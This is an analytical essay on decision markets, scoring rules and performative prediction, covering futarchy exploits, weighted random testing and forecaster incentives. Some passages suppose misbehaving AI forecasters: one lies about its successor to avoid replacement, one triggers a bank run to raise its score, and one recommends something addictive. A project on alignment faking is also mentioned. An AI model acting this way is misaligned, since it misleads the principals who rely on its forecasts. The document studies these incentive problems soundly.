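Adding traders does not by itself remove the problem. Suppose a market uses Hanson's market scoring rule, which pays traders for improving the forecast, with the quadratic score. The market gives action A an 80% chance of success and action B a 60% chance. A trader knows that the figure for B is right and that A's true chance is only 40%. If the principal takes A, a trader who has moved its forecast from 0.8 to r expects to gain

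(0.8 − 0.4)² − (r − 0.4)²

The trader would expect to gain 16 cents by correcting A's forecast to 0.4 if the principal still took A, but the principal would switch to B and the operator would cancel the trade. Stopping at 0.61 keeps A's forecast just above B's, and the trader expects to gain about 12 cents. The principal then takes an action with a 40% chance of success when B would have given it 60%. Nobody else who knows the truth has a reason to lower A's forecast below B's, because that trade would also earn nothing.

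A trader can also prevent a good action from being chosen. Suppose replacement contracts are worth 80 cents and relining contracts are worth 65. A rich trader sells replacement contracts until their price falls to 60 cents, so the company relines the main. The operator then cancels the replacement trades and returns the trader's deposit. Next year the trader can repeat the false claim with the same money. AI alignment researchers call this the futarchy exploit.

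As with the bronze bull, correcting the price pays only if traders have enough money to change the decision. If Ana and others lift the price above 65 cents, the company replaces the main, and the rich trader loses an average of 20 cents on every contract sold at 60. So the exploit is safe only for someone who can outspend all the traders who know better. A rich trader who sincerely underestimates new mains would have the same effect, and would lose no money, unlike people who are wrong in an ordinary market.

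*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a formal version. An agent repeatedly chooses between 5 and 10 and receives a tenth of the number as utility, so it should always choose 10. It relies on a logical inductor, an idealised reasoning procedure whose probabilities behave like prices in a market among trading programs. One trader starts with most of the money. It holds the forecast utility of choosing 5 at about 0.5, which is correct, and that of choosing 10 near 0, when the true value is 1. The agent therefore chooses 5. The trader's bets about 5 were accurate and its bets about 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The agent can go on choosing 5 forever because it never tries 10.

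A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested adding traders who would bet on every action, so that the market always gave each action at least a small probability. Sam Eisenstat, another commenter, replied that this would not make the dishonest trader lose any money, because its bets on an action count only if the agent takes that action. Having the agent occasionally choose at random would make those bets count, but some of the random choices would be bad. Eisenstat also pointed out that Garrabrant's example is a worst case, because it assumes a hostile trader who is rich from the start. He thought it was hard to say whether problems found this way correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, though he expected that they would.

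### Paying the forecaster a share of the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer drop the requirement of symmetry. In their scheme, an expert recommends an action, the principal always follows the recommendation, and the expert's pay depends on how good the outcome is for the principal. The simplest version gives the expert a fixed share of the principal's utility, as when a firm gives a consultant some of its stock. The expert then does best by recommending the action with the highest expected utility for the principal.

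A fixed share does not reveal how good the expert thinks the action is. For this, the principal can offer shares at a rising price. Let μ be the expected utility of the recommended action, m the expert's report of μ, and y the utility that the principal ends up with. If utilities are never negative, the principal can pay my − ½m². The expert's expected payment is then

½μ² − ½(m − μ)²

As with the quadratic score, the last term is zero when the report is honest. But the other term now increases with how good the action is, instead of with how predictable it is. In Othman and Sandholm's example, if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the expert expects 12.5 cents from recommending action 1 and about 3 cents from recommending action 2.

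This payment is equivalent to buying shares that each pay one dollar per unit of utility. Reporting m buys m shares, and the price of each additional fraction of a share rises with the amount already bought. An expert who thinks a whole share is worth 50 cents buys half a share, at which point the price has reached 50 cents per share. The expert has then paid 12.5 cents for something they think is worth 25 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule for a recommending expert is equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in this way, at prices that do not depend on the action.

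They also prove that such a rule cannot strictly reward honesty about anything except the expected utility of the recommended action and any private evidence the principal later observes. Suppose utility can be 0, 0.5 or 1. One forecast puts 90% on the middle value and 5% on each extreme, while another puts 10% on the middle and 45% on each extreme. Both give an expected utility of 0.5, so the expert expects the same payment whichever it reports. A principal who wants to know the chance of the worst outcome therefore can't rely on the report, unless the utility function already penalizes that outcome heavily enough.

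Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to a utility-based payment can make it strictly proper. Too large an accuracy bonus would bring back the preference for predictable actions. If the expert receives 1% of the principal's utility plus up to $100 for accuracy, the expert could gain by steering the principal to an action worth up to $10,000 less. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem covers every set of beliefs, including those in which two actions are almost tied, so even a tiny bonus violates its conditions. In practice, a principal might accept a tiny loss in return for a fuller forecast.

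Paying several experts by utility rules out much of what makes markets attractive. No expert may profit from the failure of the principal's project unless the other experts' information already settles the matter. Ordinary trading in conditional contracts breaks this rule because every buyer like Ana needs a seller like Ben, who makes money if the new main leaks. The principal also cannot pay experts according to how far they move its beliefs. In a prediction market, someone with nothing to add expects to earn nothing, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find that a strictly proper mechanism for decisions must sometimes pay experts whose information turns out to be useless. They suggest setting the size of each expert's reward in advance, based on how much the principal would pay to learn what that expert knows.

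An auction is another way to tie payment to utility. The principal sells the right to choose the action, and the winner pays the bid and receives a share of the resulting utility. A pessimist cannot block a good action by refusing to bid, because others can still bid. However, the winner may be the most overconfident bidder.

The principal can also have one expert recommend an action and another forecast its outcome. The first receives a share of the utility, and the second receives an ordinary accuracy score. Because the forecast comes too late to affect the choice, the second expert has no reason to lie and can report the full range of outcomes. This fails if the two experts collude or if the second also advises on the choice.

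*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring experts on their forecasts of a proxy instead of the outcome. In its example, a company is choosing between two product lines, and its manager has seen a noisy signal of how one of them will do. The experts forecast what the manager saw, and the manager scores them on that. Their scores don't depend on the decision, so the manager can always take the action that looks best. In the simulations, a signal is favourable two thirds of the time when the product will succeed and one third of the time when it will fail. An expert who thinks the product will succeed with probability p should therefore forecast a favourable signal with probability (1 + p)/3, and the manager can calculate p from this forecast. Learning agents trained this way did about as well as a statistical model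 with access to everyone's signals.

If the manager has no signal, one adviser can supply one in return for a share of the profits. The adviser must not collude with the other experts or join in their forecasting. The method also depends on the signal being a good proxy, because an expert has no financial reason to mention a danger that could never show up in it.

### The cost of specifying utility

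The principal can pay a share of its utility only if it can measure that utility. For a firm, profit may be a close enough measure. But if the water company paid its expert for every year without a leak, the expert would have an incentive to recommend replacing every main, whatever the cost. Hudson considers the need to measure utility the main weakness of Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach for AI, because people find it very hard to specify what they value. Symmetric scores avoid this problem because the principal can score a forecast without saying which outcomes it prefers.

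The principal does not need to write down a complete utility function in advance. It could ask for full forecasts, choose the action it likes best and then rate the outcome that follows. Rating one actual outcome may be easier than comparing several long lists of possible outcomes and their probabilities. But the forecaster would then benefit from high ratings, and an action can earn a high rating without producing a good outcome. Hudson warns that this approach can fail if outcomes change what the principal wants or its ability to report honestly. For example, an AI forecaster rewarded for user satisfaction could do well by recommending something addictive.

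Rewarding the forecaster according to the principal's utility also gives the forecaster a stake in what happens. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor in their guardrail to have no such stake. If the principal could state its utility exactly, it could also train an AI to maximise that utility directly, and would have less need for a forecaster.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

So far the forecaster has cared only about its payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers experts who also care which action the principal takes. A mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, about the chance of rain. The choice of venue does not affect the weather, so the mayor can check the forecast either way. The only problem is the forecaster's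 interest in which venue the mayor chooses.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 40% or more, and the forecaster gets a $50 kickback if she does. The mayor also pays the forecaster up to $1,000 under a quadratic scoring rule, so a forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports r loses an average of 1,000(r − p)² dollars. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% would lose an average of $10 by reporting 40%, but would collect the $50 kickback. The forecaster gains on average by reporting 40% whenever their belief is between about 18% and 40%.

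Boutilier proposes subtracting the forecaster's stake in the decision from its pay. Whenever the mayor rents the hall, she deducts $50, which cancels the kickback and leaves only the ordinary score. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty optimal for such a forecaster only if it is a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor does not have to announce her 40% threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster can verify her decision afterwards.

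An expert who is free to refuse may prefer to say nothing and hope for a favourable decision. To guarantee that the expert takes part whatever it believes, the principal may have to pay as much as the largest difference the decision could make to the expert. The full amount is necessary only when the interests of the expert and the principal directly conflict, and no payment is needed when they coincide. Boutilier therefore advises principals to consult experts who share their interests, who have little at stake compared with the principal, or whose employer can require them to answer.

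Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is between $40 and $60, and deducts $50. If the kickback is $60, the forecaster still gains $10 when she rents the hall, so it does better by lying if its belief is between 30% and 40%. Boutilier proves that if the principal knows each of the expert's stakes to within δ, the expert gains at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the principal always takes its estimate from the same point in the range. The incentive to lie is strongest near the threshold, where the two choices are almost equally good for the principal, so small uncertainties do limited damage.

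Giving a forecaster a share of the principal's utility does not cancel an outside stake unless the share is large. A contractor who would make $500,000 by replacing the main and holds a 1% share in the company's results would still recommend replacement even if it cost the company up to $50 million more than relining.

The mayor can find out who owns the banquet hall, but to make the same deduction for an AI forecaster, its developers would have to know which decisions the model prefers and how strongly, relative to its score. If training leaves the model caring only about its score, there is nothing to deduct. But a model that cared about avoiding replacement might gain more from a single false forecast about its successor than it could lose under any accuracy score.

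## How much random testing do honest incentives need?

Many of the failures described so far happen because nobody checks forecasts about actions the principal does not take. A forecaster can understate the value of the better option, and a rich trader can keep blocking it, without the option ever being tried. The obvious remedy is random testing, in which the principal sometimes chooses actions by chance so that disfavoured ones also get tried. In theory, a tiny amount is enough if the principal pays forecasters more for actions that rarely come up. In practice, the amount needed depends on how large those payments can get and how much harm the worst action could do.

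### How the weights cancel

Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011) how to give a decision market the same incentives as an ordinary prediction market. The decision maker assigns every action a nonzero probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and divides each score by the probability of the action drawn. A forecast about an action with a 1 in 40 probability earns 40 times the ordinary score if that action is drawn, and nothing otherwise.

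Let d be the chance of an action and s the score that a forecaster expects from its forecast if the principal takes that action. The forecaster's expected payment is the sum, over all the actions, of

d × (1/d) × s = s

The chance that an action is chosen cancels with the multiplier on its score, so the forecaster expects the same total as if it had taken part in a separate prediction market for each action and the principal could observe every outcome. Persuading the principal to favour a different action changes how often each score counts and how much it is multiplied by, but not the average. The forecaster therefore has no reason to steer the decision, and a strictly proper score makes honesty its best policy for every action.

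Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will study for those and neglect the rest. But if every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant divides the mark on the chosen question by the chance of choosing it, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

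The principal can wait until all the forecasts are in before setting each action's chance of being chosen. Forecasters only need to trust that no chance will be zero and that the payments will match those chances. If an action is never taken, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any given report, so no formula can strictly reward both for honesty. A decision market that always follows the max rule therefore cannot be strictly proper.

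The proof covers a forecaster who cares only about the score for its current forecast. A trader who plans to trade again might still mislead the others first and profit by correcting them later, as in any prediction market. Chen and colleagues found that if traders' information about one action is irrelevant to the other actions, existing results on prediction markets apply, and the market eventually pools all their information. They left the more general case open.

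### A coin toss in one decision out of 20

Suppose there are two actions, and a fair coin replaces the market's choice in 5% of decisions. The coin picks the disfavoured action half the time, so the principal takes that action in 2.5% of decisions and multiplies the payments for predicting its outcome by 40. The principal takes the favoured action in the other 97.5%, where the multiplier is about 1.03.

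The trader in this example knows that action A has a 40% chance of success when the market estimate is 80%, and that the market's 60% estimate for action B is right. Without random testing, the trader did best by lowering the estimate for A only to 61%, which earned about 12 cents. With weighted payments, doing this still earns about 12 cents on average. If the trader instead lowers the estimate to 40%, the principal tries A only once in 40 decisions, but when A is tried, the trader gains $19.20 if it fails and loses $12.80 if it succeeds. That averages $6.40 each time A is tried, or 16 cents per decision, so honest reporting now earns more.

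The futarchy exploit also now costs the trader money. A rich trader can still make the water company favour relining by selling replacement contracts worth 80 cents for 60. But the company will replace the main one time in 40 anyway, and the trader will then lose an average of $8 on every contract. That averages 20 cents per contract per decision, the same as if the company always replaced the main.

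Weighting removes decision selection bias in the same way. Let P be the probability of some situation, d the chance that the principal takes the action in that situation, and h the chance that the action would then turn out well. With ordinary refunds, the expected profit on a contract bought at price x is the sum over all situations of

P × d × (h − x)

The bias arises because situations in which the principal is likely to take the action count for more. Dividing by d leaves P × (h − x), so each situation counts according to its probability. The break-even price is then the chance of a good outcome if someone imposed the action.

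In Bailey's coin market, where A had a 60% chance of heads and B a 59% chance of being all heads, weighted payments make the expected profit on a B contract

0.59(1 − x) − 0.41x = 0.59 − x

so it is worth 59 cents from the first day, and the two coins are in the right order. In the second loss term, the operator flips an all-tails B only 2.5% of the time, but the buyer then loses 40 times the price.

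Random testing can even improve the overall result. In the market with separate morning and afternoon traders, the morning price of coin B gave no information about the random bit the morning traders had seen. With weights, a B contract would be worth 50 cents after a 0 and a dollar after a 1, so the afternoon traders could infer that bit from the price. The favoured coin would then land heads 95% of the time instead of 90%, and occasionally flipping the wrong coin would lower the overall rate of heads only to about 94%.

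All this depends on the principal choosing according to the probabilities it announces. If a board announces a 2.5% chance of dismissing the chief executive but would veto the dismissal in a bad year, the terms no longer cancel. The board can still use private information to set the probabilities, as long as it reports them truthfully and then draws at random.

### What happens without the weights

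Random choice helps much less if the payouts stay the same. Suppose traders in the coin market always respond correctly to the announcement. With no random testing, a B contract is worth a dollar on the first day. If a fair coin replaces the market's choice 5% of the time and the payouts don't change, the contract is still worth 98 cents.

The bronze bull gives a similar result. Forecast welfare was 0.25 higher with the statue than without it, although building it lowered welfare by 0.05. If a fraction ε of decisions are random, the gap becomes

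0.30(1 − ε) − 0.05

With 5% of decisions made at random, the approval contract is still worth 0.235 more than the rejection contract. The market rejects the statue only when the random share, ε, is above five sixths (about 83%). The critic who proposed the example concluded that random choice is ineffective, since a government that decided at random that often would have little use for a market. But with weighted payments, the approval contract is worth 0.70 and the rejection contract 0.75 for any ε above zero, so the market rejects the statue.

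### Can any payout structure work?

Dynomight proved in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that no payout function makes traders always bid what they believe if the operator cancels every bet whenever the closing price is below some threshold. The proof uses much the same reasoning as Chen and colleagues' argument against a chance of zero. It doesn't apply to weighted payments, because with those, some bets stand even when the price closes below the threshold.

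Dynomight had described a weighted scheme three years earlier under the name "bet re-weighting". The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested using a market to predict whether he would reinstate a banned commenter after reading their appeal. In Dynomight's version, Alexander would read every appeal that the market gave more than a 25% chance of success. For each of the others, he would roll a ten-sided die and read the appeal only if it came up ten. The stakes would then be multiplied by ten, so a trader who would have won $1 or lost $4 would win $10 or lose $40.

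The critic who gave the bronze bull example claims more broadly that no payout structure can both reward causal knowledge and let anyone act on it, because traders will price in any predictable use of their forecasts. Weighted payments are a counterexample, at least for traders who care only about their average trading profit and can afford the stakes. Such traders can predict that the principal will take the favoured action 97.5% of the time and still have no reason to change their bids. The critic considered only schemes that cancel most bets and random choice without weights.

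### Settling only the random decisions

Schemes that cancel most bets have a longer history. In a version that Hanson published in 2006, quoted on Overcoming Bias, a government rolls two dice. If both show a one, it flips a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Only bets conditional on the double one matter. Dynomight suggested a 20-sided die, and *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposed settling the bets one time in a thousand.

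Under random settlement, no bet counts when the principal decides, so the principal can decide however it likes and never has to state its chances of choosing each action. This would suit a minister or a board that can't turn its reasons into a probability. The drawback is that traders in the favoured action also go unpaid almost every time. With a 5% chance of a coin toss, their bets stand in only 2.5% of decisions, compared with 97.5% under the weighted scheme.

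Neither scheme can help with actions the principal doesn't control. A commenter on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* wanted to know whether Apple would win a lawsuit if it sued, but had no way to make Apple decide at random whether to sue. Another gave the example of writing the most highly rated piece of Narnia fan fiction, which a person can commit to attempting at random but can't commit to achieving.

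### Volatile payments and idle money

The trader who corrected the forecast for action A expects 16 cents but receives nothing in 39 decisions out of 40. The standard deviation of the payment is about $2.67, compared with 39 cents in an ordinary prediction market. People who dislike risk may stay away or report something safer than their real belief. An AI forecaster might not be risk-averse, but if developers trained it on these payments, it would probably need many more examples to learn which of its forecasts were good.

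The principal faces the same volatility. The chances it sets don't affect its average bill, but its worst possible bill grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use the budget to set the amount of random testing. Each action's minimum chance is the most the principal could owe on it before weighting, divided by the budget. Any probability left over goes to the favourite. Suppose the water company pays a quadratic score of up to $1,000 and opens both markets at 50%. It could owe at most $250 on either action before weighting, so with a budget of $10,000 it must give each action at least a 2.5% chance. To cut this minimum to 0.25%, it would need a budget of $100,000.

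Traders may also owe money they can't pay. *Securities Based Decision Markets* by Wang and Pfeiffer proposes contracts with no refund, so nobody can lose more than they paid. If relining has a 2.5% chance of being chosen, a relining contract pays $40 if the company relines the main and it holds, and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks relining would work 65% of the time should pay up to 65 cents for the contract, and will win about once in 60 attempts. The average profit is the same as under the scoring version. But the contracts are effectively lottery tickets, and an engineer like Ana may not want to be rewarded for her expertise that way.

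Rare settlement also wastes time and capital. If a sponsor sets aside $10,000 to reward traders and settles one market in a thousand, a professional trader has little reason to spend an hour researching the question. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes that the sponsor offer $10 million instead, to be returned if the bets are cancelled. An insurer could supply this for about $10,010, since it would pay only one time in a thousand. Commenters objected that money has a time value and that a few dollars above the expected payout is a very small fee for guaranteeing $10 million. One pointed out that traders could earn about 5% on government bills instead of leaving their money in a market that would almost certainly be cancelled.

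Pooling many questions is a better answer. A sponsor could open a thousand markets and announce that it will settle only one, chosen at random. The same $10 million then covers all of them, and each trader can use the same money in every market. Dynomight had suggested something similar for medical and social experiments, with markets on a hundred expensive trials. A funder would choose five at random to run, and the forecasts for the other 95 would help it decide which to run next.

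This suits a principal who makes many similar decisions and traders who have information about most of them. An AI forecaster that can study a thousand water mains with little effort could expect a fairly steady income. Ana, who knows the soil around only one of them, would still depend on a thousand-to-one chance to earn anything.

### The cost of manipulation

The bronze bull's critic also argues that rare settlement makes it cheap to buy a decision. Suppose two contractors compete for a government job, and the government settles the bets 1% of the time, choosing between them with a coin toss. Otherwise it picks the contractor with the higher price about 80% of the time. The worse contractor spends heavily to keep its own price on top. It then gets the job through its price in 79.2% of cases (0.99 × 0.8), and loses its stake in only 0.5%. If the job is worth B to the contractor and it stakes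 L, it comes out ahead as long as

0.792B > 0.005L

so it could profitably risk about 160 times the value of the job. An honest trader who bet against it would also need a great deal of money and would collect only 0.5% of the time.

The calculation shows how much the contractor would be willing to stake, but not how much it would need to. If honest traders also bet a hundred times as much as usual, the contractor must stake a hundred times as much to move the price, and manipulation costs as much on average as in a market that always settles. The defenders of random settlement expect insurance and larger rewards to persuade honest traders to bet that much. Pooling would help, since a trading firm could use the same capital to oppose manipulation in many markets at once. But the critic is right about thinly traded markets with stakes of ordinary size.

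Weighted payments have an advantage here because they automatically raise the stakes on bets that are unlikely to stand. If the contractor bids up its own price, its bets almost always stand. If it sells the rival's contracts, those bets stand only one time in 40, but any loss is 40 times as large. A firm that could go bankrupt would escape most of that loss, so the operator would need to collect the full amount in advance. Even then, the contractor might think the job was worth the expected loss.

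### When the worst action is a disaster

If relining is 15 percentage points less likely to work than replacement, a 2.5% chance of choosing it lowers the water company's chance of success by less than half a percentage point. But every action must have a nonzero chance, including actions that everybody agrees would be terrible. An AI agent that made a thousand decisions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic action, would have a 63% chance of taking at least one. Cutting the chance per decision to one in a million would reduce this to about 0.1%, but it would multiply the payments by a million.

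The principal can remove a dangerous action from the list before the market opens, but then it can't reward honest forecasts about that action and has to judge the danger some other way. It can also keep the action on the list and give it a smaller chance of being randomly chosen than the others. A commenter on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* noted that under random settlement these chances can be unequal as long as they don't depend on the market prices. Whoever draws up the list still has some power over the result, because splitting one action into two near-identical ones could double its share of the random choices.

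Traders must also believe that the principal will carry out whatever action is drawn. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who is choosing between two developers and would sometimes have to knowingly hire the slower one. They thought this was not credible and that decision markets would probably need a more believable mechanism before anyone used them. The principal is most tempted to draw again when the drawn action is very bad, and if traders expect that to happen, they lose their incentive to forecast honestly about that action. Software that draws the action publicly and carries it out automatically would be more believable than a manager, but it would also remove the last opportunity to stop a disastrous action.

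### Hanson's random rejections

In Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes a less harmful form of random testing for futarchy, randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals the market has approved. He reasons that failing to make a good change usually does much less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, though the estimates of what happens with it could still have selection bias.

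A commenter asked whether the contracts would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. In the bronze bull example, they would. If both ordinary and random rejections count, the price of rejection contracts rises only from 0.60 to 0.61. If only random rejections count, it rises to 0.90, because the market approves the statue mostly in good times and a random rejection can happen only after approval. Approval contracts are worth 0.85, which is correctly 0.05 lower, since the statue lowers welfare by that amount.

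However, a proposal that the market rejects still has no chance of adoption. A rich trader could therefore block a good proposal by selling approval contracts and get the money back every time. Hanson's version also assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice, but in a financial crisis, rejecting a rescue package may be riskier than adopting it.

For elections, where nobody would accept a random winner, Hanson has suggested markets whose trades stand only if the vote is almost tied, since the winner is then close to random. Dynomight thought this was a good idea but pointed out that a narrow result can have effects of its own. If one candidate's supporters would riot after a close defeat, the market's forecast for the other candidate would include unrest that a clear victory would have avoided.

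### Avoiding random choice with a proxy

Proxy forecasting, described in the previous section, needs no random choice, because experts forecast a signal that the principal can check whichever action it takes. However, the incentive is weaker. In the simulations by Wang and Pfeiffer, a 30-point error about a product's chance of success becomes a 10-point error about the signal, which costs the expert only a ninth as much under the quadratic score. The principal can compensate by multiplying all payments by nine, which is much less extreme than multiplying a few of them by 40.

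Wang and Pfeiffer also describe a version for a principal that has no signal and can't wait for the outcome. The principal asks two experts what they have seen and rewards them for agreeing. To stop them from giving the same answer every time, it uses their answers on earlier, similar tasks to penalise agreement that doesn't depend on what they saw. One expert's signal then serves as the proxy for scoring everyone else's forecasts. The experts must not collude with each other or with the other forecasters, and their signals must be independent given the truth. Two copies of one AI model would be a poor choice, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

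### Geodesic's research markets

In 2025 Geodesic, an AI safety startup, used decision markets to choose research projects for MARS, a mentoring programme in Cambridge, England. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* listed nine proposals in three groups, and Geodesic promised to run the one with the best forecast in each. Traders on Manifold bet on several measures of success, including whether a project would lead to a post with at least 50 upvotes on the forum LessWrong, a paper within nine months, acceptance at a leading machine learning conference, and ten citations within a year. Geodesic averaged the forecasts to rank the proposals. As far as Geodesic knew, nobody had publicly used futarchy to choose specific research projects before.

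A reader asked whether Geodesic would randomise some of its choices. It declined, saying that the options were all of a similar kind, the market was making the decision, and the mentors were trading too, as Hanson recommends. This is a reasonable answer to selection bias, since the people most likely to have private information could put it into the prices. But it does not address the incentive to misreport, because anyone who wrongly bet against a good proposal would get their play money back once it lost. Random testing would also have carried little risk here. In the group with two proposals, a 5% chance of deciding by coin toss would have meant a 2.5% chance of running the less popular one, and the worst likely result was a slightly less useful research project.

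JasonB announced the three winners and said that the markets on the other proposals would be cancelled. One winner, Goal Crystallisation, was to study whether an AI model that pretends to share its trainers' goals keeps its own goals through training. According to *A post mortem for my goal crystallisation project*, the team couldn't get a positive result and had to shut the project down. This doesn't show that the market chose badly, because a good project can fail and nobody ran the two proposals it beat. Even with random testing, one round would have given too little evidence to tell. Geodesic would have to hold such markets many times, and occasionally run a losing proposal, to find out whether the traders' favourites do better.

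## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome it describes?

The forecasts discussed so far affect outcomes only by determining which action the principal takes. But other people read forecasts too, and their reactions can make a forecast more or less accurate. A prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is called a performative prediction. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of the Federal Reserve predicting a recession. Firms then build fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. Business owners may cut back even if they don't trust the forecast, as long as they expect others to trust it.

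Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI model forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability of p, the probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper announces a 30% chance of a run, one happens about 25% of the time, and if it announces 70%, one happens about 72% of the time. But announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are exactly right, because the second term is then zero. These are fixed points, predictions that are still accurate after the newspaper has announced them. All three would be honest forecasts, but the chance of a run would be 10% after the first and 90% after the last.

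At least one fixed point exists if the probability changes smoothly with the announcement. If people react abruptly, there may be none. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases and a forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so no forecast can be accurate.

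### Why accuracy payments reward inaccurate forecasts

Suppose that announcing a probability r makes an event happen with probability q = 0.2 + 0.5r. The only accurate announcement is 0.4. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster's average payment in dollars is 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)², which in this case simplifies to

0.8 − 0.1r

The payment is highest when r is 0, so the forecaster says the event will never happen, and it happens 20% of the time. Being wrong by 20 percentage points costs the forecaster 4 cents. But the false report also lowers the event's probability from 40% to 20%, which makes the outcome more predictable and so earns the forecaster 8 cents.

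In the bank example, the forecaster earns most by announcing that a run is certain. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, and the forecaster earns an average of 94.6 cents. The accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% each earn 91 cents, and a forecast of about 3%, the most profitable of the reassuring ones, earns 92 cents. A forecaster that cared only about its score would therefore cause a run that it could probably have prevented.

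A little calculus shows why this is common. Let q′ be the rate at which the event's probability changes with the announcement. As the announcement increases, the average payment changes at the rate

2(q − r) + q′(2r − 1)

At a fixed point, q equals r, so the first term is zero. The second term is zero only if the announcement has no influence at that point or the fixed point is exactly 50%. Otherwise the forecaster can earn more by moving away from the accurate forecast.

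Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any strictly proper score that is smooth enough. They assume that the relationship between announcements and outcomes is also smooth, and that it is drawn at random from a distribution that gives no particular value or slope a positive probability. Under these assumptions, the probability that the forecast with the highest expected score is a fixed point is zero. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

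The direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, compares two kinds of reaction. If events move towards the forecast, the forecaster gains by exaggerating, as in the example above. If events move away from the forecast, the forecaster gains by moving its forecast towards 50%. For example, a forecast that a candidate is almost certain to win may persuade the candidate's supporters to stay at home, making the result closer.

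Chan also considers fining forecasters who fail an audit. Suppose the forecaster in the simple example reports r, fails with probability (r − 0.4)² and is then fined c dollars. Its best report is 0.4 − 0.05/c, so a $1 fine raises the report from 0 to 35% and a $10 fine raises it to 39.5%. Chan proves that under a strictly proper score no fine is large enough to make the report fully honest, unless the honest forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%. Paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying on the audit alone does work, because the forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable outcome. However, an auditor who can tell how far a report is from the honest forecast must already have a good idea of that forecast, and Chan does not know how to fine an algorithm.

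### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper bound on how inaccurate the best-paid forecast can be. Under a strictly proper score, an honest forecaster's expected payment forms a curve when plotted against the probabilities of the outcomes. The forecaster gains more by shifting those probabilities where the curve is steeper, and loses more by reporting falsely where it bends more sharply. The error is at most the forecast's influence times the steepness of the curve, divided by how sharply it bends.

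For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no question, the forecast's error is at most half its influence. In the simple example, one extra percentage point in the announcement changes the event's probability by at most half a point, so the forecast can be wrong by at most 25 points, and it was wrong by 20. If one extra point changes the probability by at most a tenth of a point, the limit is 5 points.

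For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows the maximum influence can make the error as small as they like by using a score based on an exponential curve, which bends sharply relative to its slope. But this makes the penalties very uneven. If the influence is 0.5 and the designer wants an error of no more than about 0.7 percentage points, a small mistake near a probability of two thirds is penalized roughly 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. An AI model trained on this score might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with such a small error limit must have very uneven penalties.

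No proper score can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. The best possible bound on the error shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence on the outcome. This matters for decision mechanisms because a principal often wants to know how good or bad an outcome will be, not just whether a project will succeed.

Simulations suggest that the errors would often be large enough to matter. Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear relationships between forecasts and outcomes, with five possible outcomes, and found the highest-scoring forecast under the quadratic scoring rule for 948 of them. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. A quarter of the forecasts were off by more than 0.138. These relationships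 were arbitrary, so the simulations don't show how much real forecasts influence outcomes.

A group of AI models could have more influence on an outcome than any one of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. People who consult different models may therefore be reacting to much the same mistake.

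### Training that settles on a fixed point

All these results concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when choosing what to report. Many training procedures instead adjust the model to match the outcomes that occurred, without considering how a different forecast would have changed them.

In the simple example, if a model's first announced forecast is 0%, the event happens 20% of the time. If its developers retrain it on these outcomes, its forecast becomes 20%, and the event happens 30% of the time. With further retraining, the forecast rises to 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and keeps approaching the accurate answer of 40%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same cycle in deployed machine learning systems, where a model's predictions change the data that developers use to train later versions.

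Oesterheld and colleagues show that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks in small steps, also leads to fixed points under suitable conditions if each step ignores the forecast's effect on the outcomes. Prediction markets end up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market. An AI system that did most of the trading would not meet this condition.

If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast can determine which one the model reaches. In the bank example, a model that first forecasts 50% ends up at 10% after enough retraining, while one that first forecasts 65% ends up at 90%. Both models are accurate in the end, so the newspaper would have no reason, based on their records, to prefer the one that keeps the bank safe. The quadratic score is also the same at 10% and 90%. The exponential score is best at either the highest or the lowest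 fixed point because of the shape of its curve, regardless of which is better for the bank.

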